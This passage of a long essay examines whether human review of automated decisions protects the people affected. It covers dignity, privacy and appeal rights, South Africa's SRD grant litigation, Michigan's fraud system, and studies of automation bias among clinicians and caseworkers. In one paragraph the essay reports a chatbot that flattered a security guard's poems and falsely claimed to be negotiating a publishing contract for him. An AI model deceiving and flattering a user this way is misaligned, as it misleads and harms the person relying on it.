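These arguments are about who makes the decision, so human review may not satisfy them. In the interview, Tasioulas says he primarily means a right to have a human decide, not a right to appeal against a machine's decision. By that standard, Britain's new rules involve a human too late, because software can decide first and a human steps in on request. He does count Article 22 of the GDPR as a qualified form of the right. His chapter leaves open how humans and AI systems might acceptably work together, so applying his argument to a reviewer extends it.

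### Deciding for the right reasons

A decision can match a rule that played no part in producing it. Tasioulas gives the example of software trained to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, which turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the picture. It could be right nearly every time for a reason that has nothing to do with wolves. The last of the four arguments applies this to people:

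1. People deserve decisions made for the reasons that justify them.
2. Only an agent who grasps moral reasons can act on them.
3. AI systems detect patterns and do not grasp moral reasons.
4. So an AI system cannot give a person her due, even when it reaches the right result.

Susienka relies here on the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who wrote about autonomous weapons in 2015. They argued that moral judgement requires capacities such as moral imagination, or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, and that robots cannot have these even in principle. That is a bold claim to make about any technology, and it is less obvious now that software can write fluent moral reasons for almost any decision.

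Tasioulas asks whether the stated reason helped bring about the decision. This is a better test because fluency does not help a system pass it. A justification composed afterwards, sometimes by a separate program, fails. Many explanations humans give for their own decisions also fail, and he expects critics to bring this up.

The argument also applies to fewer decisions than its first premise suggests. A library that charges a fixed daily fine for late books does not need anyone to grasp a moral reason each time. Grasping moral reasons matters more where officials have discretion, for example over a prison sentence or an emergency payment to a family in trouble. The argument risks proving too much as well. An official who must follow a rigid checklist doesn't act on moral reasons either, so the people he deals with would have the same complaint. The Oxford abstract may be referring to a similar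 problem when it warns that a right to a human decision could give us more than we bargained for.

A reviewer's understanding must also be able to affect the outcome. The caseworker may know that the claimant will lose her flat if the payments stop. But if his screen only lets him record whether the flag matches the bank records, his knowledge doesn't affect the decision or help her.

### Small decisions and grave ones

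Most automated decisions are minor. When an insurer uses a computer to refuse a driver its cheapest premium, it would be odd to say that somebody must bear the moral weight of the refusal, or that the computer wrongs her because it will never need insurance itself. Only a modest version of the complaint about objectification applies here. The insurer should let her supply a relevant fact that its form left out, and it should not insult her, but it can meet both requirements without a human.

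Whether a decision needs a person depends on more than how serious it is. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares two serious decisions, diagnosing cancer and sentencing criminals. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosis, so it hardly matters whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But something seems to be lost when a robot judge passes sentence, even if the sentence is less biased than a human's. A plausible explanation is that a diagnosis establishes whether a tumour is there, whereas a sentence condemns someone and determines what the community will do to her. Choosing a treatment differs from both because it depends on what the patient wants from the rest of her life, which may be why Susienka's examples include doctors.

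So the arguments from ownership, reciprocity and moral reasons are strongest for grave decisions that pass judgement on a person or determine how others will treat her. Whether the claimant's deposits came from a loan is a question of fact, and she should want the most accurate answer from any source. But calling her a fraudster and cutting off her income accuses and penalises her, and she has a stronger claim to have a person take responsibility for that. It doesn't follow that the law should guarantee a human decision in general. Huq rejects such a right, although Susienka lists him as an advocate of it.

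### Respect owed and respect felt

People can feel respected when they aren't, as the claimant might with a kind official who has no power to help her. She can also resent a process that treated her well. Experiments measure these feelings, so they cannot show what the office owes her. The feelings still matter, because humiliation is a harm in itself.

Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer had, for example, frozen a bank account or turned someone down for a promotion. Many reacted first to the indignity or strangeness of a computer making the decision. One said sarcastically that the rejected employee must feel really valued, and another complained that there was no "sense of negotiation". But some thought moral language was out of place, because a computer simply does what people tell it.

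The interviews did not include a human decision-maker for comparison, so nobody can tell how many participants would have resented the same refusal from a bank manager. Two later online studies, with 325 and 65 participants, found that the style of explanation had little effect on how just a decision seemed, unless people saw several styles side by side. These studies reveal little about dignity, since the researchers had dropped the questions about respectful treatment after early tests, partly because they were hard to apply to a computer.

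In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) report four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total, and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants considered personnel decisions fairer when a human made them than when an algorithm made identical ones, because they believed the algorithm had ignored context and qualities that are hard to quantify. This gives employers one more reason to keep a nominal reviewer.

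In two experiments from 2022, researchers asked participants directly about respect. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues presented decisions by a human or an AI system in six areas of personnel management. Participants generally felt that the human treated them with more respect. They also felt better treated when the decision went their way, and on some measures they preferred good news from the AI system to bad news from a human. *Medical AI and Human Dignity*, by Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, used medical scenarios. Participants' sense of dignified treatment depended more on who decided when the decision was a diagnosis, and more on the outcome when it was about allocating scarce resources.

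The finding on diagnosis seems to conflict with Tasioulas's example, in which a patient might not mind who or what detects the cancer. Both may be right, because a patient can want a person beside her when she hears the news without wanting that person to read the scan. These studies mainly compare a human who decides with a machine that decides. A caseworker who confirms the machine's result is somewhere in between, and the results do not show whether people would feel respected by him.

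### Another pair of eyes

Human attention can also be an indignity. To discover the loan, the caseworker has to read the claimant's bank statements, where he may also find payments to a fertility clinic or a divorce lawyer. She may prefer software, which could process the same statements without any person learning about those payments.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of workers around the world helping to improve its voice assistant, Alexa, and that some of them transcribed recordings from customers' homes. They sometimes shared clips in internal chat rooms to get help with an unclear word or because they found a clip amusing. In July a whistleblower told the Guardian that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex while they graded the responses of its assistant, Siri. Apple suspended the programme, apologised and promised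 to use recordings in this way only if customers opted in.

These workers checked the software's performance and made no decisions about the speakers, so they were not humans in the loop. The speakers lost privacy because people listened to them, and at most they got a slightly better assistant in return.

People who review chatbot conversations can make decisions about individual users. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* says that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may inform the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A novelist whose murder scene was flagged would need a reviewer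 to recognise it as fiction, but the reviewer could clear her only by reading what she wrote, along with anything personal she mentioned in the same conversation.

A better review tends to expose more of the claimant's life. Under the European regulators' guidelines, a reviewer should consider several sources of information, and each additional source shows him more about her. A caseworker who barely glances at her file invades little of her privacy but also gives her little protection. The office could black out payments that look irrelevant, but it does not know in advance which line contains the innocent explanation, whereas the claimant does. If the office asked her about the deposits first, she might settle the matter with one message from her sister, before anyone read her statements.

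## Does a reviewer give the person analysed any say?

If the benefits office asked the claimant about her deposits before anyone opened her statements, she would gain privacy and also take part in a decision about her own income. People who want a human in the loop to protect autonomy may be hoping for this kind of participation. But a caseworker can have full control over the software without giving the claimant any influence on what happens to her.

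### Whose autonomy?

A policy of preserving "human autonomy" may only mean that the operator stays in charge of the machine. For example, the powers that Article 14 of the AI Act requires belong to the overseer, not to the person analysed. If the caseworker considers the flag on the claimant and freely decides to confirm it, he has exercised his own autonomy, but the claimant may not know that he exists.

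Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji agrees with this research that software can weaken a professional's judgement even when he keeps the formal authority to decide. But Ji also asks whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

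This criticism is part of a larger argument about choices that shape a life. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for decisions that transform a person, cannot easily be undone, and leave her aware of the life she did not choose. Ji sees an *illusion of opting* when AI seems to offer such a choice while weakening the person's ability to make it. One case in the paper is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

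Ji's remedy is to judge AI systems by whether they protect people's ability to form, question and revise their own aims. This standard is demanding, and Ji's argument for it is conceptual, so the argument doesn't show which kinds of oversight would meet the standard. The standard also fits the claimant imperfectly, because nobody offered her a choice of futures. But Ji says that failing to appeal can look like a free choice from outside, and this applies to the claimant. If the office's letter mentions a right to appeal and she doesn't use it, her file will look as if she accepted the result.

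*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) draws on the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who describe self-government as including the ability to work out what matters to you and to make important decisions about your life accordingly. Rubel and his co-authors hold that a full moral assessment of an algorithm must consider agency, autonomy and respect for persons. An algorithm could therefore be accurate and unbiased and still play a part in wronging someone.

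The claimant has no right to decide whether she qualifies for benefits, so the office doesn't violate her autonomy just by refusing her. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that it is wrong to treat someone as incapable of governing herself when she is capable. An office that cuts off her income because of a pattern in her bank account, without asking a question she could easily answer, comes close to treating her that way. On their view, the software cannot respect or disrespect her because it is not a moral agent, but the people who design and use it have duties towards her. A violation is also more serious when more is at stake. Having to stop at a red light hardly counts as one, but losing her rent money disrupts most of her other plans.

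### What the caseworker would have to be able to do

The claimant might want to refuse automated treatment altogether. The caseworker would then have to assess her claim another way, without seeing the flag and in about the same time as the software takes. If he has already seen the flag, her refusal comes too late to stop it from influencing him. If refusing means a three-month wait, only claimants with savings can wait that long. An advantage of refusal is that she wouldn't need to know what the software got wrong.

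She might instead accept the software and supply the fact it lacks, that the money was a loan from her sister. To do this, she must be able to reach the caseworker, and he must be able to accept evidence that the software has no field for. The office's rules must also let him give that evidence weight. A text message from her sister will not help if he may consider only payslips and tax records.

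A conclusion can be wrong even when the data are complete. Suppose the software had recorded the loan but treated any sudden rise in deposits as a sign of undeclared work. The claimant would have no fact to add, and would have to argue that borrowed money isn't wages. To assess that argument, the caseworker needs to know how the software inferred undeclared work from the deposits, and he needs the authority to reject that inference. If he agrees with her, he may have the power to correct only her file, although the software has probably made the same mistake about other people.

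She also needs him to be able to reverse the result. A proper reversal would restart her payments, refund what the office withheld and remove the flag from her record. Even then, he could not give her back a flat she had already lost. Ji uses the term "counterfactual reparation" for attempts to restore opportunities a system has closed off, for example through second chances and lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation.

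Computer scientists have developed a narrower idea called *recourse*, which means showing a person what she could change to get a different result. The claimant might be advised to keep her deposits below a certain amount next month, which she could do by turning down her sister's help. Ji objects that recourse usually begins after somebody else has set the target, and here it would teach the claimant to live in a way the software classifies as honest. Recourse would let her get her money back without giving her a way to tell the office that its idea of an honest claimant is wrong.

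### Does a hearing need a human?

Nothing so far shows that a human must hear the claimant. Huq separates the claimant's interest in taking part for its own sake from her interest in giving reasons that might change the result, and argues that neither establishes a right to a human decision.

Huq first uses existing law as a rough guide to how much people value taking part for its own sake. The American right to counsel in criminal trials mostly protects the defendant's choice of a lawyer to participate for him, rather than his own participation. A defendant who represents himself must follow strict forms and may find the proceedings as baffling as any algorithm. If a claimant wants to understand an automated result, another program may explain it better than an official could. Huq suspects that what remains is a wish to talk to a human, which might be little more than an aesthetic preference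 and might fade as people get used to machines.

Huq takes the interest in giving reasons more seriously. His example, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the authorities refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that someone in her position may have the information needed to correct the decision. But he warns against designing a system around her case, because human review can introduce new errors and people whom the software rightly refused will appeal too. An official has no easy way to tell them from people refused in error.

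Huq also considers a cheaper version, in which only people who narrowly exceed the software's threshold may appeal to a human. The claimant could then be denied an appeal because two months of doubled deposits put her far above the threshold, even though her explanation would clear her completely. A score based on how suspicious the known facts look cannot show how much an unknown fact would change the assessment.

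His most awkward point for supporters of human review is that some rules make a person's explanation irrelevant. A law requiring people to "drive reasonably" lets a driver explain the circumstances, whereas under a limit of 50 miles per hour only the driver's speed matters. Many benefits rules resemble the speed limit. If the law counts every deposit as income, the claimant will get no money by explaining that a deposit came from her sister, however sympathetic the caseworker is.

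Someone who values participation can reply that this describes a failure to hear the person analysed. Typing an explanation into a box that nobody reads lets her express herself, but she is heard only if what she says could change the listener's mind and therefore the decision. A caseworker who may consider only a closed list of facts cannot respond to her in this way, so adding him to the process gives her no say.

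The reply is good, but it supports giving her a hearing that responds to what she says, whether or not a human conducts it. An online form that took account of the loan would give her more of a say than that caseworker. A human reviewer is most useful when the person analysed has a reason that the form's designers didn't anticipate. Software that can read a free-text explanation and ask follow-up questions reduces this advantage. But somebody still needs the authority to accept a reason that the rules didn't list, and the office may be unwilling to give that authority to a program or a junior caseworker.

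### South Africa: human appeals without new evidence

In South Africa, the loan from her sister could have disqualified the claimant from a real benefit, the Social Relief of Distress grant. It pays adults with little or no income 370 rand a month (about 23 US dollars, according to the legal scholar Gaffley). The social security agency accepts applications only online and checks them automatically against government databases and bank records. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a hypothetical unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The bank check finds the deposits and disqualifies her, and she gets no chance to explain them.

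The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that challenged the rules in court with the campaign #PayTheGrants, points out that relatives often send someone money for food because she cannot get the grant. The agency then treats this money as a reason to refuse her again.

Rejected applicants could appeal to humans, as Twala (2025) explains in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the case. They had 90 days to appeal, again only online, to an independent tribunal whose members the minister appointed. But they could not submit any evidence or information that they had not already given the agency when they applied. A competent and conscientious tribunal member with full power to reverse the decision might therefore never learn that the money had paid for a funeral.

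The government conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow and that a wider one, with new evidence and a complete rehearing, would have to replace it. The wider appeal was not yet available to applicants, but the National Treasury relied on it to defend automated checks that were already in use, arguing that it would provide a remedy for anyone the agency had wrongly excluded.

The state had a better argument about money, since it can't pay everyone. The Treasury considered bank checks the most reliable evidence of who has an income, and estimated that ignoring loans and gifts could add as much as 60 billion rand a year to the cost of the grant. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but required them to be reasonable and fair, and not designed to exclude people who were entitled to the grant. The number of approved applications had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million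 between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect.

On 23 January 2025 he declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The Institute for Economic Justice quotes his conclusion that the government persisted with the bank checks to cut costs by reducing the number of beneficiaries. He required the agency to accept applications at its offices, and he narrowed the meaning of income and financial support to regular payments that benefit the recipient and that she has a legal right to receive. The law firm Fasken, in *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), adds that rejected applicants would be able to present new evidence on appeal.

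Allowing new evidence would help only applicants who appeal. A narrower definition of income would also help someone who never appeals, as long as the agency can tell her sister's loan from a wage. This definition also answers Huq's point about rules, because the source of the money would matter and the applicant's explanation would therefore be worth hearing.

Applicants have had to wait for any of this because the government obtained leave to appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills. In the High Court, the government had suggested that applicants could borrow a smartphone from friends or relatives, or from their chief in rural areas. The appeal judges reserved their decision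 and had not ruled by late November 2026. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that a government department was waiting for the ruling before completing a new policy on income support.

At the August hearing, the organisations behind the case argued that 99 per cent of appeals fail and that the database checks wrongly exclude 33 per cent of people. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports these figures as the organisations' claims, not as findings of the court. Even if the 99 per cent figure is accurate, it is little evidence of how many applicants deserved the grant, because the appeals process described in the same report repeated the checks behind the original refusal. A tribunal that applies the same definition of income to the same bank records will nearly always get the same answer.

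### The people who do not appeal

An appeal that accepts new evidence would still help only those who use it. Huq thinks appeals are more likely to depend on wealth, knowledge or social class than to come only from people with a good case. In South Africa, people refused an SRD grant need the internet even to complain. The campaigners say in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) that roughly 14 per cent of eligible people lack internet access.

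The claimant in the benefits office would face less obvious obstacles. She would have to open the letter, realise that the decision may be wrong, work out that the deposits caused it, and get something in writing from her sister before the deadline. None of this is especially hard for someone with time and some experience of official letters, but it is much harder for someone who has just lost her income and is looking for somewhere to live.

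An office can therefore have an excellent record on appeals and leave most of its mistakes uncorrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office stops payments to 1,000 people, of whom 300 are honest. One hundred people appeal, 80 of them honest, and the caseworkers restore payments to exactly those 80. The reversal rate is 80 per cent and the reviewers have made no mistakes. Yet 220 honest people still have no income. The share of wrongly treated people whom the review protects is the share who appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed:

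(80 ÷ 300) × (80 ÷ 80) ≈ 27 per cent

Better reviewers could not raise this figure, because the current ones have already decided every appeal correctly. The office would have to get more of the honest claimants to appeal, or stop relying on them to do so.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of appeals that succeed. A manager could mistake it for the share of errors that get corrected, and a critic could mistake it for the share of all stoppages that were wrong, which in this example is 30 per cent. People with good evidence may be more likely to appeal, so their success rate is a poor guide to everyone else's cases. To find out how many mistakes remain, the office would need to reopen a random sample of the cases in which nobody appealed.

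The office may have little incentive to do that. Every honest claimant who gives up saves it money, and each successful appeal leaves one fewer person with both a grievance and the ability to pursue it. A right to review on request, like Britain's, is valuable to the 80 people in the example who got their payments back. The other 220 had the same right, and some of them may have needed the money more.

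If the caseworker had to contact every flagged claimant before stopping payments, the claimant would not need to know she had a right to appeal or guess why the software had flagged her. She would still need to answer the phone, and the caseworker would need to believe her about the loan.

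## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The caseworker has information that the software lacks once the claimant has told him about the loan. To correct the software's mistake, he must also notice that her account conflicts with the flag, rather than dismiss what she says as typical of fraudsters. If his overrides are wrong more often than right, the office would make fewer mistakes without him.

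The reviewer can correct the software about one woman whose sister has just confirmed the loan, even if the software is much better than he is at spotting undeclared work in general. But if he sees only the bank data that the software used, he has to interpret that data better than the software did, which is hard for someone who opens dozens of files a day.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office pays 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud. The software flags 160 of the fraudsters and 490 of the 9,800 honest claimants. About three-quarters of the 650 people it flags are innocent, even though it finds four in five fraudsters and wrongly flags only one in twenty honest claimants. This happens because honest claimants far outnumber fraudsters.

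A hasty caseworker clears 20 per cent of the false flags, while a careful one clears 80 per cent. Each also clears 5 per cent of the true flags by mistake.

| | No review | Hasty caseworker | Careful caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people still flagged | 490 | 392 | 98 |
| Fraudsters still flagged | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| Share of remaining flags that are false | 75% | 72% | 39% |
| Share of overrides that are right | – | 92% | 98% |

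The hasty caseworker is right in 92 per cent of his overrides, but he still leaves 392 innocent people to lose their payments. Even a caseworker who cleared flags at random would be right about three times in four, because three-quarters of the flags are false. So the office can't use the accuracy of its reviewers' overrides to show that they protect anyone. An honest claimant needs to know what share of the false flags reviewers clear. The office can learn this only by rechecking flags that reviewers confirmed.

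The careful caseworker still leaves 98 innocent people flagged. If he believes some kinds of people more readily than others, the people he is slower to believe may be overrepresented among the 98.

Nobody looks at the 9,350 files without a flag. Forty of them belong to fraudsters the office would like to find, but an honest claimant is better off if nobody opens her file. In other systems, a missing flag does the harm. If the software fails to flag a woman's cancer, she needs somebody to look at her scan anyway.

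### Why people follow a wrong output

The hasty caseworker may be lazy, but automation bias also affects people who are trying to do the job well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result from it. In an error of *omission*, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on the cockpit's automated cues and stops looking for trouble himself. In an error of *commission*, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker stops a woman's payments even though he has her sister's message in front of him.

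One explanation is how people allocate their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that this accounts for both relying on automated advice and adopting it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people may overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgement superior to their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, complex tasks and time pressure may increase the bias, while having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces it.

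*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people also defer more to an output when it is harder to check. In the benefits office, confirming a flag might take one click, while clearing it would take a phone call, a document from the sister and a written reason.

Following the software isn't always a bias, because agreeing with it is sensible when the caseworker has no other information and the software is usually right. In the invented office most flags are wrong, but the caseworker may never find that out if nobody tells him what happened to the people whose flags he confirmed.

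Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a system after seeing it make errors, even when it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is called *algorithm aversion*. A caseworker with this habit might clear the claimant for no good reason, which would help her this time, but he would be just as ready to disbelieve the software if it had correctly found nothing wrong with her.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

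Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

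When the system's suggestion was right, radiologists of all experience levels chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20 per cent of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25 per cent and very experienced ones in 46 per cent. These figures are alarming for trained specialists, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, warns against applying them directly to hospitals, partly because the AI system was simulated.

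A newer pilot study, which a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham published in July 2026, used a real commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes the experiment. Ten readers judged mammograms first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. For cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these images slightly less.

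When the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the patients, up from 21 per cent unaided. Seeing the images a second time might explain some of that improvement, but it would hardly explain why the readers missed more cancers. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which is dangerous for a patient whose cancer the tool overlooked.

False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings per group is very few, but the pattern resembles the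 one Dratsch and colleagues found. An office that has its newest staff check flags may be choosing the people most easily misled by wrong ones.

### A child abuse hotline with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a glitch caused a tool to show wrong risk scores to workers who handle real reports of child abuse. It would be unethical to do this deliberately. Since August 2016, the tool has shown the county's hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to send for investigation. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that the glitch had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs.

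De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers sent for investigation 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those where the glitch alone had caused the label. So they were more sceptical of wrong labels, but most families with a wrong label still faced an investigation. What the caller had said may have justified some of those investigations.

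The workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the tool had understated, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The researchers found no such clear correction of scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The workers' review therefore helped children whose risk the glitch would have hidden more than it helped parents whom the glitch made look dangerous. Workers may well fear overlooking an abused child more than troubling an innocent family.

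In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, but even the correct score could misjudge a family. The researchers therefore also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but to 15 per cent of the others. The hotline workers had evidently noticed real needs that the displayed scores understated.

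The workers could notice the tool's errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed only a number. If it had listed its inputs, the workers might have discovered the glitch, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. The study could not test which of these conditions mattered. Most of the errors were also small.

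The legal and policy scholar Green (2022) is more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The Allegheny study is some of the best evidence that people can catch errors in real work, but it doesn't quite refute Green, because even the study's well-informed workers let most of the wrong "mandatory" labels stand.

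### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a partial review that found a 93 per cent error rate for Michigan's MIDAS software. The state later completed the review, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

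| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share reversed in the review | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The investigators may not account for all of the difference between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates, because the two groups of cases probably differed to begin with. The investigators' cases included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If the investigators had started with the same mixture of true and false flags and had cleared no true ones, they would have had to clear about 86 per cent of the false flags to bring the error rate down from 85 to 44 per cent, which would make them better than the careful caseworker in the invented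 office.

The agency listed the reasons for the reversals in an interim statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had rechecked about half of the cases that had involved staff. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no wages after that. Spread over 13 weeks, her earnings come to 500 dollars a week, so she appears to have lied in every week she claimed benefits.

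An investigator who followed this practice would have reached the same false conclusion as the computer, however carefully he worked. To avoid that error, he would have needed permission to reject the average and weekly wage records, which the agency said employers were often reluctant to supply. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new from her. In 7.5 per cent, nobody had considered relevant information that arrived after the decision.

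The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. For them, the fraud accusation and the penalty that came with it were mistakes, but a reversal did not always mean that the state owed someone money.

The review also confirms that an office can learn little from appeals. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, but the agency identified about 44,000 wrong findings among the cases that nobody had appealed. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

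### Checking what a language model wrote

A reviewer may also have to check a text, such as a language model's summary of a patient's record. This differs from checking a flag, because a summary can be accurate except for one sentence, or leave out an important fact.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of a model's drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing. Five of the physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in, though the patient could have told him she had no splint. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing notes manually left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so the researchers think these details were probably unimportant. One invented passage is not enough to estimate how often reviewers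 miss such errors.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by a model and some by physicians. They made over 20 per cent fewer edits to the model's drafts, and senior doctors judged the two sets of edited summaries equal in overall quality. However, the senior doctors rated the edited model drafts about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented or garbled statements. Most of these errors were minor, such as events in the wrong order. Doctors may make fewer edits to a good draft because it needs fewer corrections, but busy doctors may also read it less closely.

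Human review can greatly reduce errors in text. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. According to the paper, omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. If a model summarised the claimant's file as "deposits doubled for two months, no declared income", the caseworker could confirm both statements from her bank records, but he would have no reason to look for the letter in which she had mentioned her sister.

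Wrong diagnoses from language models have much the same effect as wrong scores. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their own diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 5,900. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which misleading outputs nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases. The accuracy of residents who had completed their breast imaging rotation stayed about the same.

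Many people suspect that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### When the software is usually right

How much a reviewer contributes also depends on how good the software is compared with him. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the caseworker does.

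They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the humans or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The more specific question for the claimant is whether software with a caseworker does better than the software alone. Where humans outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed humans, adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

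One of the studies they discuss shows both patterns with the same experimental design. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software.

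The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again find that people with AI do better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one, although the two analyses share hardly any studies. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better together among the flawed assumptions people make about oversight.

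These averages are less discouraging for the claimant than they look, because most of these experiments were not designed to measure the advantage a caseworker has in being able to phone the claimant. Someone judging a hotel review in an experiment, for example, can't phone the guest to ask whether she stayed there.

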